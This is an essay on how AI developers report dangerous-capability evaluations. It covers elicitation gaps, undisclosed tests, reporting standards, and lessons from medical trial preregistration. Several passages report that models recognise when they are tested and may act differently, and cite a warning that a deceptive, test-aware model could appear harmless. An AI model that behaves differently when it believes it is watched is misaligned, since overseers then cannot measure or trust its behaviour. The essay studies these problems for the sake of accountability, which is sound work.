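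In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported their tests for dangerous capabilities. His review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, includes three cases in which better methods of drawing out a model's abilities, or a different way of counting, produced a much higher score.

On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap between the testers.

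Meta's tests seemed to rule out dangerous hacking ability in one of its models. When other researchers repeated the tests using better methods to draw out the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous. Meta's conclusion was probably right, but its tests couldn't support it.

In the third case Google DeepMind revised its own figure. It had scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, counting one attempt at each task, and later recalculated the score with several attempts, which gave about 0.72. The model had not changed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

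1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. How many attempts a test should allow depends on the danger being tested. Someone using a model for research can often run it repeatedly and keep the best output, so a single attempt understates how useful the model is. Repetition helps less when the user has only one chance or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably soon do much better, but later reported results from one.

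Stein-Perlman mainly complains that developers don't explain how they get from a score to a conclusion about safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI judged it to be below the threshold for high risk without saying what result would have put it above. Anthropic wrote, when discussing Sonnet 3.7, that the biology test LAB-Bench had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. It later used the test for Claude 4 and reported that its models were below the threshold, without repeating the warning.

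He describes his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic survey. The examples show how far a score can move, but not how often this happens or that any developer tested badly on purpose. Good elicitation takes time, which staff often lack before a release. But incentives still bias the results in the developer's favor. When a model does surprisingly badly at using a computer, the team looks for a fault, and Anthropic found a faulty zoom tool behind one such score. A surprisingly low score for hacking looks like good news, so people have less reason to investigate it. Over time, errors that make models look safe will tend to go uncorrected, even if everyone involved is honest.

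Since that review, outside groups have tested some models before release. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a tester can verify. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Having a second team test a model makes it more likely that flaws in the first team's testing will be noticed. However, METR assessed an early snapshot in September and did not cover weapons or hacking. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

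### Tests that the model recognises

Better elicitation doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to detect a test *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model that has this ability and can also deceive could appear harmless in tests but act differently in use. The developer could then report every result accurately and still give readers a false idea of how the model will behave.

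Fortune (2025), citing the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported that the model often recognized when it was being tested and in one exchange wrote to researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 were "significant, and not always verbalized", so testers can't find every case by reading what the model writes.

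For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator examine each transcript from a set of automated behaviour tests, using tools for reading the model's internal states. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a specific choice it made. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results showing that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

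Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.57%, a little over half the true rate. If it recognises 95%, the developer will measure 0.05%, one-twentieth of the true rate.

The real effect could be smaller, or even in the opposite direction. A model that believes nothing is at stake may break a rule it would otherwise follow, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. The developer also cannot solve the problem by discarding the 43% of transcripts and reporting the rest, because the most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise as artificial, and too few of them would remain.

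Readers need a measurement of how the model's behaviour changes when it stops treating the situation as a test. According to cheema, Anthropic's card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of that change, and its confusing wording makes it hard to tell even how often the model is aware of being tested. Apollo Research points to steering, which testers used on Mythos Preview, as one way to measure the effect. Testers alter the model's internal signals while it runs and observe what it does. If they can weaken the signals that mark a situation as a test, they can compare the model's behaviour with and without them. This requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

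Anthropic deserves some credit for seeking out and publishing evidence that weakens its own safety case. But the warning appears in the same document as the reassuring results, and readers who can't tell how much the warning should lower their confidence may well ignore it. The difficulty extends beyond one company's tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

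### What the developer doesn't know

In July 2026 Anthropic re-read old transcripts and discovered incidents it had missed. It could not have reported them earlier because it didn't know about them, whereas in the cases Kwon describes, bad news that comes out late suggests that managers had withheld it. Outsiders, however, can't tell whether a company overlooked an incident or hid it.

A developer's statement that it found no incidents is only as reliable as its search. Suppose staff read *n* randomly chosen transcripts and find no incidents. If incidents occur in a share *r* of all transcripts, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit for *r* of 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean transcripts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million transcripts. If reviewers notice only half of the incidents they read, the limit doubles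 to 6,000. Readers can calculate this limit only if the developer reports how many transcripts it read and how well its reviewers detect known cases.

Sometimes no single company has all the information about an AI system. One firm may train a model and another may build a product on it, and neither sees everything that happens to the product's users. Allmendinger and colleagues note that this can limit what companies are able to disclose. The vendors who sold AI products to US cities, for example, said they didn't know what data had gone into the underlying model.

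A developer can still disclose the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Such admissions are more useful with numbers, such as the share of transcripts that anyone has reviewed.

### Intent and error

Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* cautions that exaggerated claims aren't necessarily deliberate, because it is difficult to know how well a model performs. It discusses an older example, Google's PaLM. Readers who trusted the press release would have overrated the model, which most people now consider worse for most purposes than the earlier GPT-3.5. PaLM benefited less than other models from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and often did worse with them.

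Outsiders can get some evidence of bias by checking whether a company's errors tend to favor it. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that at least nine out of ten would help it is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Such a record would show that the results were biased, but not that the bias was intended, because a team that investigates only disappointing results will produce the same pattern without planning to. Mistakes that hurt the company, such as the faulty zoom tool, are some evidence of good faith, but the company also has the most reason to find and announce them.

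Better evidence of intent would be a dated record showing that staff had seen an unfavourable result before they published a favourable one. Outsiders rarely see such records, but they can see when a developer abandons a method or warning it previously defended, as Anthropic did with its ten attempts and its caution about LAB-Bench. Anthropic may have had a good reason for each change, but it knew its earlier position, so it can't attribute the missing explanation to ignorance.

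## What publishing the method involves

Most disclosures give a conclusion and some of the results behind it. A developer that also publishes its method explains what it counted, how it ran each test, what result would have changed its conclusion, and who edited the text. Readers can then judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and sometimes repeat the work.

### How many claims an outsider can check

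In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. On a six-field rubric for reproducibility, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully specified the *protocol* (how it ran and scored the test), or outsiders had no access to the relevant context of the evaluation. A developer can fix the first two problems by writing more carefully, but the third may require it to release data or code, or to give an outsider access.

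Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the claims were selected at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Chaudhury also wrote the rubric, and another scorer might rate some claims differently. The audit doesn't show how many of the claims were false. An Archie Chaudhury speaks for the benchmarking company LayerLens in the interview *On AI Benchmarking*. If this is the same person, Chaudhury has a commercial interest in showing that developers' own claims are hard to check.

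Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* found a similar gap in a larger sample of 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. A claim can be well supported even if an outsider couldn't repeat the test, which may partly explain why Mahule's share of well-supported claims is higher than Chaudhury's figure.

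Ambiguous wording is the easiest of these faults to correct. It also undermines the rest of a disclosure, because nobody can test a claim without knowing what would make it false. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptive claims, such as a score on a named test, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. They argue that normative claims have greater consequences but come with less evidence. One of their examples is "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". To assess that sentence, a reader would need to know what the evaluation covered, how the testers ran and scored it, and what qualifications the scorers had. "Low" could mean lower than last year's model, lower than a limit in the company's safety framework, or low in the writer's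 opinion.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions for such sentences: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. The third often causes the most trouble, since a developer may have run a sound test of one thing and drawn a conclusion about another.

### Definitions and protocols

Every published number depends on a decision about what to count. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting users. A company has to decide how to avoid counting the same person twice, and if two companies do this differently, readers can't compare their figures.

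Counting misuse is harder, because a company knows how many violations of its rules it has detected but not how many occurred. Suppose a developer reports that its filter detected 1,000 violations in a million conversations. Its staff then read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and find ten violations, including any the filter had caught. At that rate, there would be about 5,000 violations in the million conversations, and the filter would be catching roughly one in five. (With only ten cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 2,700 to 9,200.) If the developer improves its filter, detected violations may double the following year even though users behave as before. Readers could easily mistake the increase for a rise in misuse unless the developer explains which quantity it is reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of random sampling, which social media companies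 already use to estimate how much hate speech they miss.

Test scores can also be hard to compare when models are tested differently. Google published a score for its Gemini model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, next to a score for GPT-4. Google had prompted Gemini to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a standard prompt with five worked examples. Bommasani and colleagues argue that comparing the scores directly obscured this difference. A developer may also change the number of attempts from one model to the next. According to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, OpenAI scored its o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition, by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, but used eight attempts for its successor, o3.

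The question format can determine whether a new model seems more dangerous than the old one. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's version, the model chose a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare this with later results from SecureBio, which made the test. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this wasn't concealment. But OpenAI did not warn readers of its report that the easier format might hide an improvement.

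*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the most detailed list of what a developer should state about a test. The developer should say which version of the model it tested and whether that version was identical to the one it released. If it tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how much the released version differs in ability. It should also say which safeguards were switched on and how often the model refused to answer, because a model that refuses half the questions will score low even if it could answer them correctly, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The description of elicitation should cover the prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and text, and any extra training.

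Developers can publish some details of their method in a single sentence. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, records that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Without that statement, readers would not know whether the scores applied to the released version.

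The developer also needs to say how uncertain a score is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation and science department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89%. A model that scored 87% on the same test might therefore be no better.

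### Thresholds and unreported tests

A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the test is easy enough that any model with that ability would pass it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state which scores would be strong evidence that the ability is present or absent, and why. Their example is an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices with a science degree average 60%. Helping someone in a real laboratory is harder than answering such questions, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert-level help. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so the developer should test further.

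The developer should also say whether it chose these thresholds before or after it saw the results. Suppose there are four reasonable ways to analyse a trial, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on each. If the developer commits itself to one of them, it has a 30% chance of wrongly reporting that the model is safe. If it can pick whichever looks best afterwards, and the four are independent, the chance rises to

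1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but it would still favour the developer. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences deal with this problem through *preregistration*, recording their plan and main measure before they know the results. Under STREAM, a developer may do this in public or by giving the plan to a credible third party. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that later proves a document hasn't changed, would also fix the plan in advance.

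Developers usually judge risk from several tests together, so they also need to publish a rule for combining them. In one STREAM sample, a developer raises its risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of the conditions are a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices who use the model and a success rate of at least 40% for testers trying to get past its safeguards. Reed and colleagues concede that rigid rules may be unwise while the science of testing is young, so they ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the developer can revise as it learns more. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test, but neither had told readers how different results would have combined to change its conclusion.

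Readers also need to know about tests that the developer ran but did not report, including any it abandoned. Otherwise, they can't tell whether five good results are all there were or the best of twenty. One line for each test would be enough, giving the model version and the reason for leaving out the result. STREAM covers part of this by requiring a developer either to report how the model did under other important test conditions, such as with different tools or safeguards, or to state that it did not try any. McCaslin and colleagues also include a sample in which a developer says that it assessed 12 further threat scenarios and is withholding the details because they are hazardous. Readers then know that the work exists and can ask who has seen it.

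### Review, redaction and correction

Before test results are published, people interpret them, argue about them and edit the text. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release, because a team that had two days may have missed something. Developers should also report any notable disagreement and how they settled it. In one hypothetical example, three of eight safety staff object to the company's risk rating, an outside panel backs the rating by two votes to one, and the company publishes all of this. Such disclosures are uncomfortable for developers, but readers can learn more from them about the strength of the evidence than from the rating.

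ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a fixed format for this kind of background, including the choices behind an evaluation and the reasons for them. This background could be a section of an existing system card.

STREAM has no criterion for disclosing who edited or approved the report itself, although one sentence is enough to do this, as with METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2. A similar sentence in a risk report would name the team that wrote the report, the departments that could change it, and the person who had final approval.

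Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for research papers that make safety claims. By default, authors release everything an outsider needs to repeat the test. If that would be dangerous, they show the material to a confidential panel and publish a summary, the reasons for each redaction, and a statement of what the panel reviewed. If even a confidential review is impossible, they may mention the result, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This last rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it limits what a developer can claim when it keeps its evidence secret.

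The proposal was written for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that can reject papers, but nobody can reject a system card in the same way. Anthropic's safety framework promises public risk reports with as few redactions as possible, and private versions for outside reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, with published assessments by two outside bodies, yet important sections of the risk report remained redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

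Finally, the developer should explain how it corrects errors, a subject that none of STREAM's criteria covers. A dated list of changes, like the one in Anthropic's system cards, covers mistakes the company has already accepted. A full procedure would also cover where outsiders can report a suspected error, who decides whether they are right, and whether the old figure stays visible. LayerLens has set up a public error log for its own evaluations. Anyone can report a scoring error or an unfair comparison, the company credits the person who found it, and problems it can't fix remain on the page. In August 2026 the log listed no findings, open or fixed, so it was too early to know whether the procedure works.

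### Three reporting standards

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, STREAM and *Evaluation Cards* each set out what a developer or tester should publish, but they work at different levels.

| Standard | Subject | What it asks for | What happens to missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) | A company and its main model | Regular answers to the same 100 questions | The company leaves the field in place and gives a reason |
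| STREAM (2025) | Benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers | Up to 28 details, all in one document | An independent party sees it and confirms this in the report |
| *Evaluation Cards* (2026) | Public test scores of all kinds | The settings and background behind each score | The database shows readers that it is missing |

Bommasani and colleagues based their proposal on the transparency reports of social media companies. Google published the first in 2010, with figures on government requests to remove content or hand over information, and 88 companies had published one by 2021. These reports put the information in one place, under predictable headings, and the better ones explained its context. However, each company chose what to include and how to measure it, so it could emphasize what suited it. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, likewise says that disclosure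 at a company's discretion is less useful for accountability than standardized, regular disclosure.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore have outsiders set the questions, the 100 indicators of the transparency index, and ask companies to explain how they calculated each figure. Fixed questions can bring out statistics that a company would be unlikely to volunteer. For example, a recent European law made the social network X report its content moderators by language. X had more than 2,000 whose main language was English but at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish.

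To show what a finished report would look like, the researchers had to combine answers from nine AI developers, because most disclosed too little on their own. Even then, 18 of the 100 questions had no answer from any developer. Many of the other answers lacked context or a method, and it was often unclear whether they were complete. The format also inherits a weakness from social media, where companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm the figures.

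STREAM covers a much narrower subject in much more depth. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a whole point for a fuller answer. To discourage empty compliance, the designers replaced vague prompts with specific ones. A developer must state, for example, the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key. The model report itself must include all the details, even those available elsewhere. The designers think a report that falls short on any applicable criterion does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the test. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for accurately describing a bad test.

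Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. For its best-documented test, the report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so for 11 of 23, and the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so developers could have improved their scores by copying one another.

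The omissions limited what readers could conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of its test, so that comparison is rough. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no examples, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or the ability to plan.

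No report met the other seven criteria. Among other things, none included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have overturned its conclusion. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores measure only how far practice was from the standard. All three researchers had helped to design STREAM, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

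Because experience suggests that developers rarely fill in new forms, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database that gathers published results automatically and marks what is missing. It also traces each score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, the database shows who reported GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH, and that the score is for accuracy on the advanced section of a particular set of 500 questions.

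Of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to run the test again. For 180 model-test pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Hardly any results can be compared this way, because 98.2% of model-test pairs were reported by only one party.

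The figures for missing settings may exaggerate how often developers leave settings unpublished. The database relies on automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteers, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card. Its field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every test, but that doesn't prove that nobody had made a plan. The approach is still valuable because it doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, treats a blank field as a claim that nobody has made, not an error.

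The available standards fit question-and-answer tests best. STREAM does not yet cover trials with human volunteers or attempts to break a model's safeguards. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, also leaves out attempts to break safeguards, and it does not cover the interpretation of results or the special difficulties of testing models that act on their own. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on all of these.

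### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose a developer writes that "testing found no significant increase in risk." The sentence doesn't identify the test, the model or the kind of risk. "Increase" needs a point of comparison, which might be an older model, a search engine or no help at all. "Significant" could mean large enough to matter, or it could be the statistical term for a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Readers also can't tell whether the test could have detected an increase.

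Developers can explain their test methods when they choose to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

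An invented developer with a larger trial of this kind could replace its vague sentence with the following:

> In May, an outside testing company asked 140 science graduates to spend two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It divided them at random into two equal groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use our model with its safeguards switched off, in the version we later released (4.1). Graders who did not know which group had written a plan scored it from 0 to 100. The internet group averaged 31 and the model group 33, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval: −3 to 7). The standard deviation in each group was 15. In April, we had told the government's AI institute that we would treat the model as a concern unless this interval stayed below 10 points, which was the lead that trained biologists had over graduates in a pilot. We ran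 one other trial, on chemical weapons, and report it in the next chapter. We removed four passages from the published task. The institute has read them and agrees that they are hazardous. Our safety team wrote this section, our lawyers could edit it, and the head of safety approved it. The individual scores, the grading guide and an address for reporting errors are in the appendix.

This version makes a narrower claim, because it covers written plans but not laboratory work and gives a limit on the increase instead of ruling one out. An outsider can recalculate the averages from the individual scores, ask the institute when it received the threshold, and ask the testing company whether the description is right. Another team could repeat most of the trial. The developer could still put the short sentence in its summary if it pointed readers to the full account.

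The details also reveal whether the evidence supports the conclusion at all. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error on the difference is about

*t* × 15 × √(2/*n*),

where *t* is close to 2. With 70 people in each group this gives 5 points, and the interval runs from −3 to 7. With only ten in each group the margin is 14 points, so the same difference of 2 points would have an interval from −12 to 16. Neither result is statistically significant, so a developer could write "no significant increase" about both. But the smaller trial can't exclude an increase of 10 points, the level the developer had said would concern it. The accurate wording would be closer to what Anthropic wrote about Claude Opus 4, when it said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

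## Whether publishing the method makes disclosures more accurate

A developer could publish an account as full as that one and still have made half of it up. The case for publishing methods depends on several separate claims about cause and effect:

- A developer that has published its plan can't quietly change its main measure or its threshold after seeing the results.
- If a developer has listed its tests, outsiders will notice when one goes missing.
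- A detailed account contains more facts that someone can check, so a false one is more likely to come apart.
- Readers can compare companies that use the same definitions.
- People find honest mistakes when they have to write a procedure down.

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers had to state their methods in advance long before anyone asked AI developers to.

### One set of trials, two accounts

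A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, including exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results of those analyses and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. The company can also publish its trials in the medical journals that doctors read. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA and journal accounts of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

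| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article claimed success | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journal articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

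Leaving out the unpublished trials would by itself have raised the share of positive results from 51% to 73%, because 37 of the 51 published trials really were positive. The 11 rewritten trials accounted for the rest of the increase. For nine of them, the article left out the planned main result. With a public list of trials and their plans, readers would have been able to see which trials were missing and which had been rewritten.

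The FDA also applied the same definition of success to every company's trials, which was a significant result on the main measure named in advance. This allowed the researchers to compare the drugs and calculate that the journals had exaggerated each drug's effect by between 11% and 69%.

Stating a method in advance evidently didn't make the public account accurate. The plan was useful only to a reader who also had the list of trials, the raw data and the power to refuse the drug's approval. The study can't show how much each of these contributed. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had withheld bad results or journals had rejected them.

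Registration later became public. Leading journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials in a public database. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA had judged unsuccessful, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

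The follow-up's list of trials gives a registration number for eight of those 15. All eight were published, though two appeared only in a combined article that presented a positive result. Of the seven without a number, six were never published. We would expect this if registering a trial publicly makes it hard to leave unpublished. But a company that didn't intend to publish a trial also had less reason to register it, and five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have improved reporting even without the new rules.

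### Before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration on trial results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit on that measure.

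The most persuasive evidence comes from within the later trials, so it doesn't depend on medicine having stayed the same for forty years. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the one the researchers had named as the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

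Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%. No earlier trial had registered in advance and every later one had, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. They could rule out that newer trials compared their drugs with stronger treatments, because about the same share used a placebo in both periods. But they couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had also taken a more direct part in running the later trials.

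### Plans that researchers ignored

Publishing a plan does not ensure that researchers follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its earlier plan. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their measures if they disclose and explain the change. Of 67 trials, 58 broke this rule. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main measures and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new measures per trial that the researchers did not identify as new.

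These figures count departures from plans, not false conclusions. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, said in a reply about one trial that they had found nothing that would change a reader's interpretation. The project did not assess whether each change made a treatment look better. It cites an earlier review that found studies of this question, in which switching measures favoured significant results in half of the trials.

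The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

Twenty groups of researchers answered the published letters. In a second paper on the project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that nearly all of the answers contained mistakes or misunderstandings. Some researchers thought they could settle their measures after a trial had begun, provided nobody had yet analysed the data. Others argued that readers should simply trust them. One trial of blood pressure drugs had several conflicting sets of "planned" measures in different registers and documents. An AI developer could easily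 have the same problem, with one threshold in its safety framework, another in a system card and a third in an internal plan. To limit its later choices, the developer would have to say which dated document counts as the plan.

The plan also has to be specific. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs that researchers had adjusted their analysis until it gave a significant result. Registration by itself made no detectable difference, often because the entry was too vague to rule anything out. Studies that had registered a detailed analysis plan showed fewer such signs. Careful researchers may be more likely to write detailed plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

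### Catching false accounts and honest mistakes

Detail exposes false accounts, but in medicine the useful detail has usually been the raw data. John Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, asked for the data behind many of the trials submitted to it and described the results in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020). According to *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, a review of research practices, he concluded that 30–40% of these were "zombie" trials, whose results were either hopelessly muddled or clearly fraudulent.

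During the Covid pandemic, several reviews of the evidence concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, a plan for a method of spotting untrustworthy trials, reports that one trial's spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. Once reviewers excluded that trial and others that appeared to be fabricated, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit.

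Readers can rarely identify a bad trial from the description of its method. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that problematic trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them from sound ones. Identifying them often required individual patient data, which is frequently unavailable after publication.

For an AI test, the equivalent data are the model's answer to each question and the score for each answer. Inventing thousands of transcripts that are consistent with one another and with the average score takes far more work than inventing the average alone, although a language model could now help with this.

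There is less evidence that publishing a procedure exposes honest mistakes. The COMPare team put all of its working sheets online, and readers pointed out two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. This shows that outsiders can find mistakes after publication, but it is harder to show that authors find their own while writing. Among the heart trials, 14 of the 25 later articles included a diagram accounting for participants at each stage, compared with 5 of the 30 earlier ones. The numbers in such a diagram have to add up, so authors have a chance to notice missing patients, but Kaplan and Irvin didn't measure whether anyone did.

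### How far the comparison carries to AI tests

A developer can run a test on its model, see the result, and then publish a plan for the test as if it hadn't been run. Researchers who register a drug trial on time can't do this, because the patients haven't taken the drug yet.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. Many researchers use language models to label data, and they can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. The paper proposes that researchers register the whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

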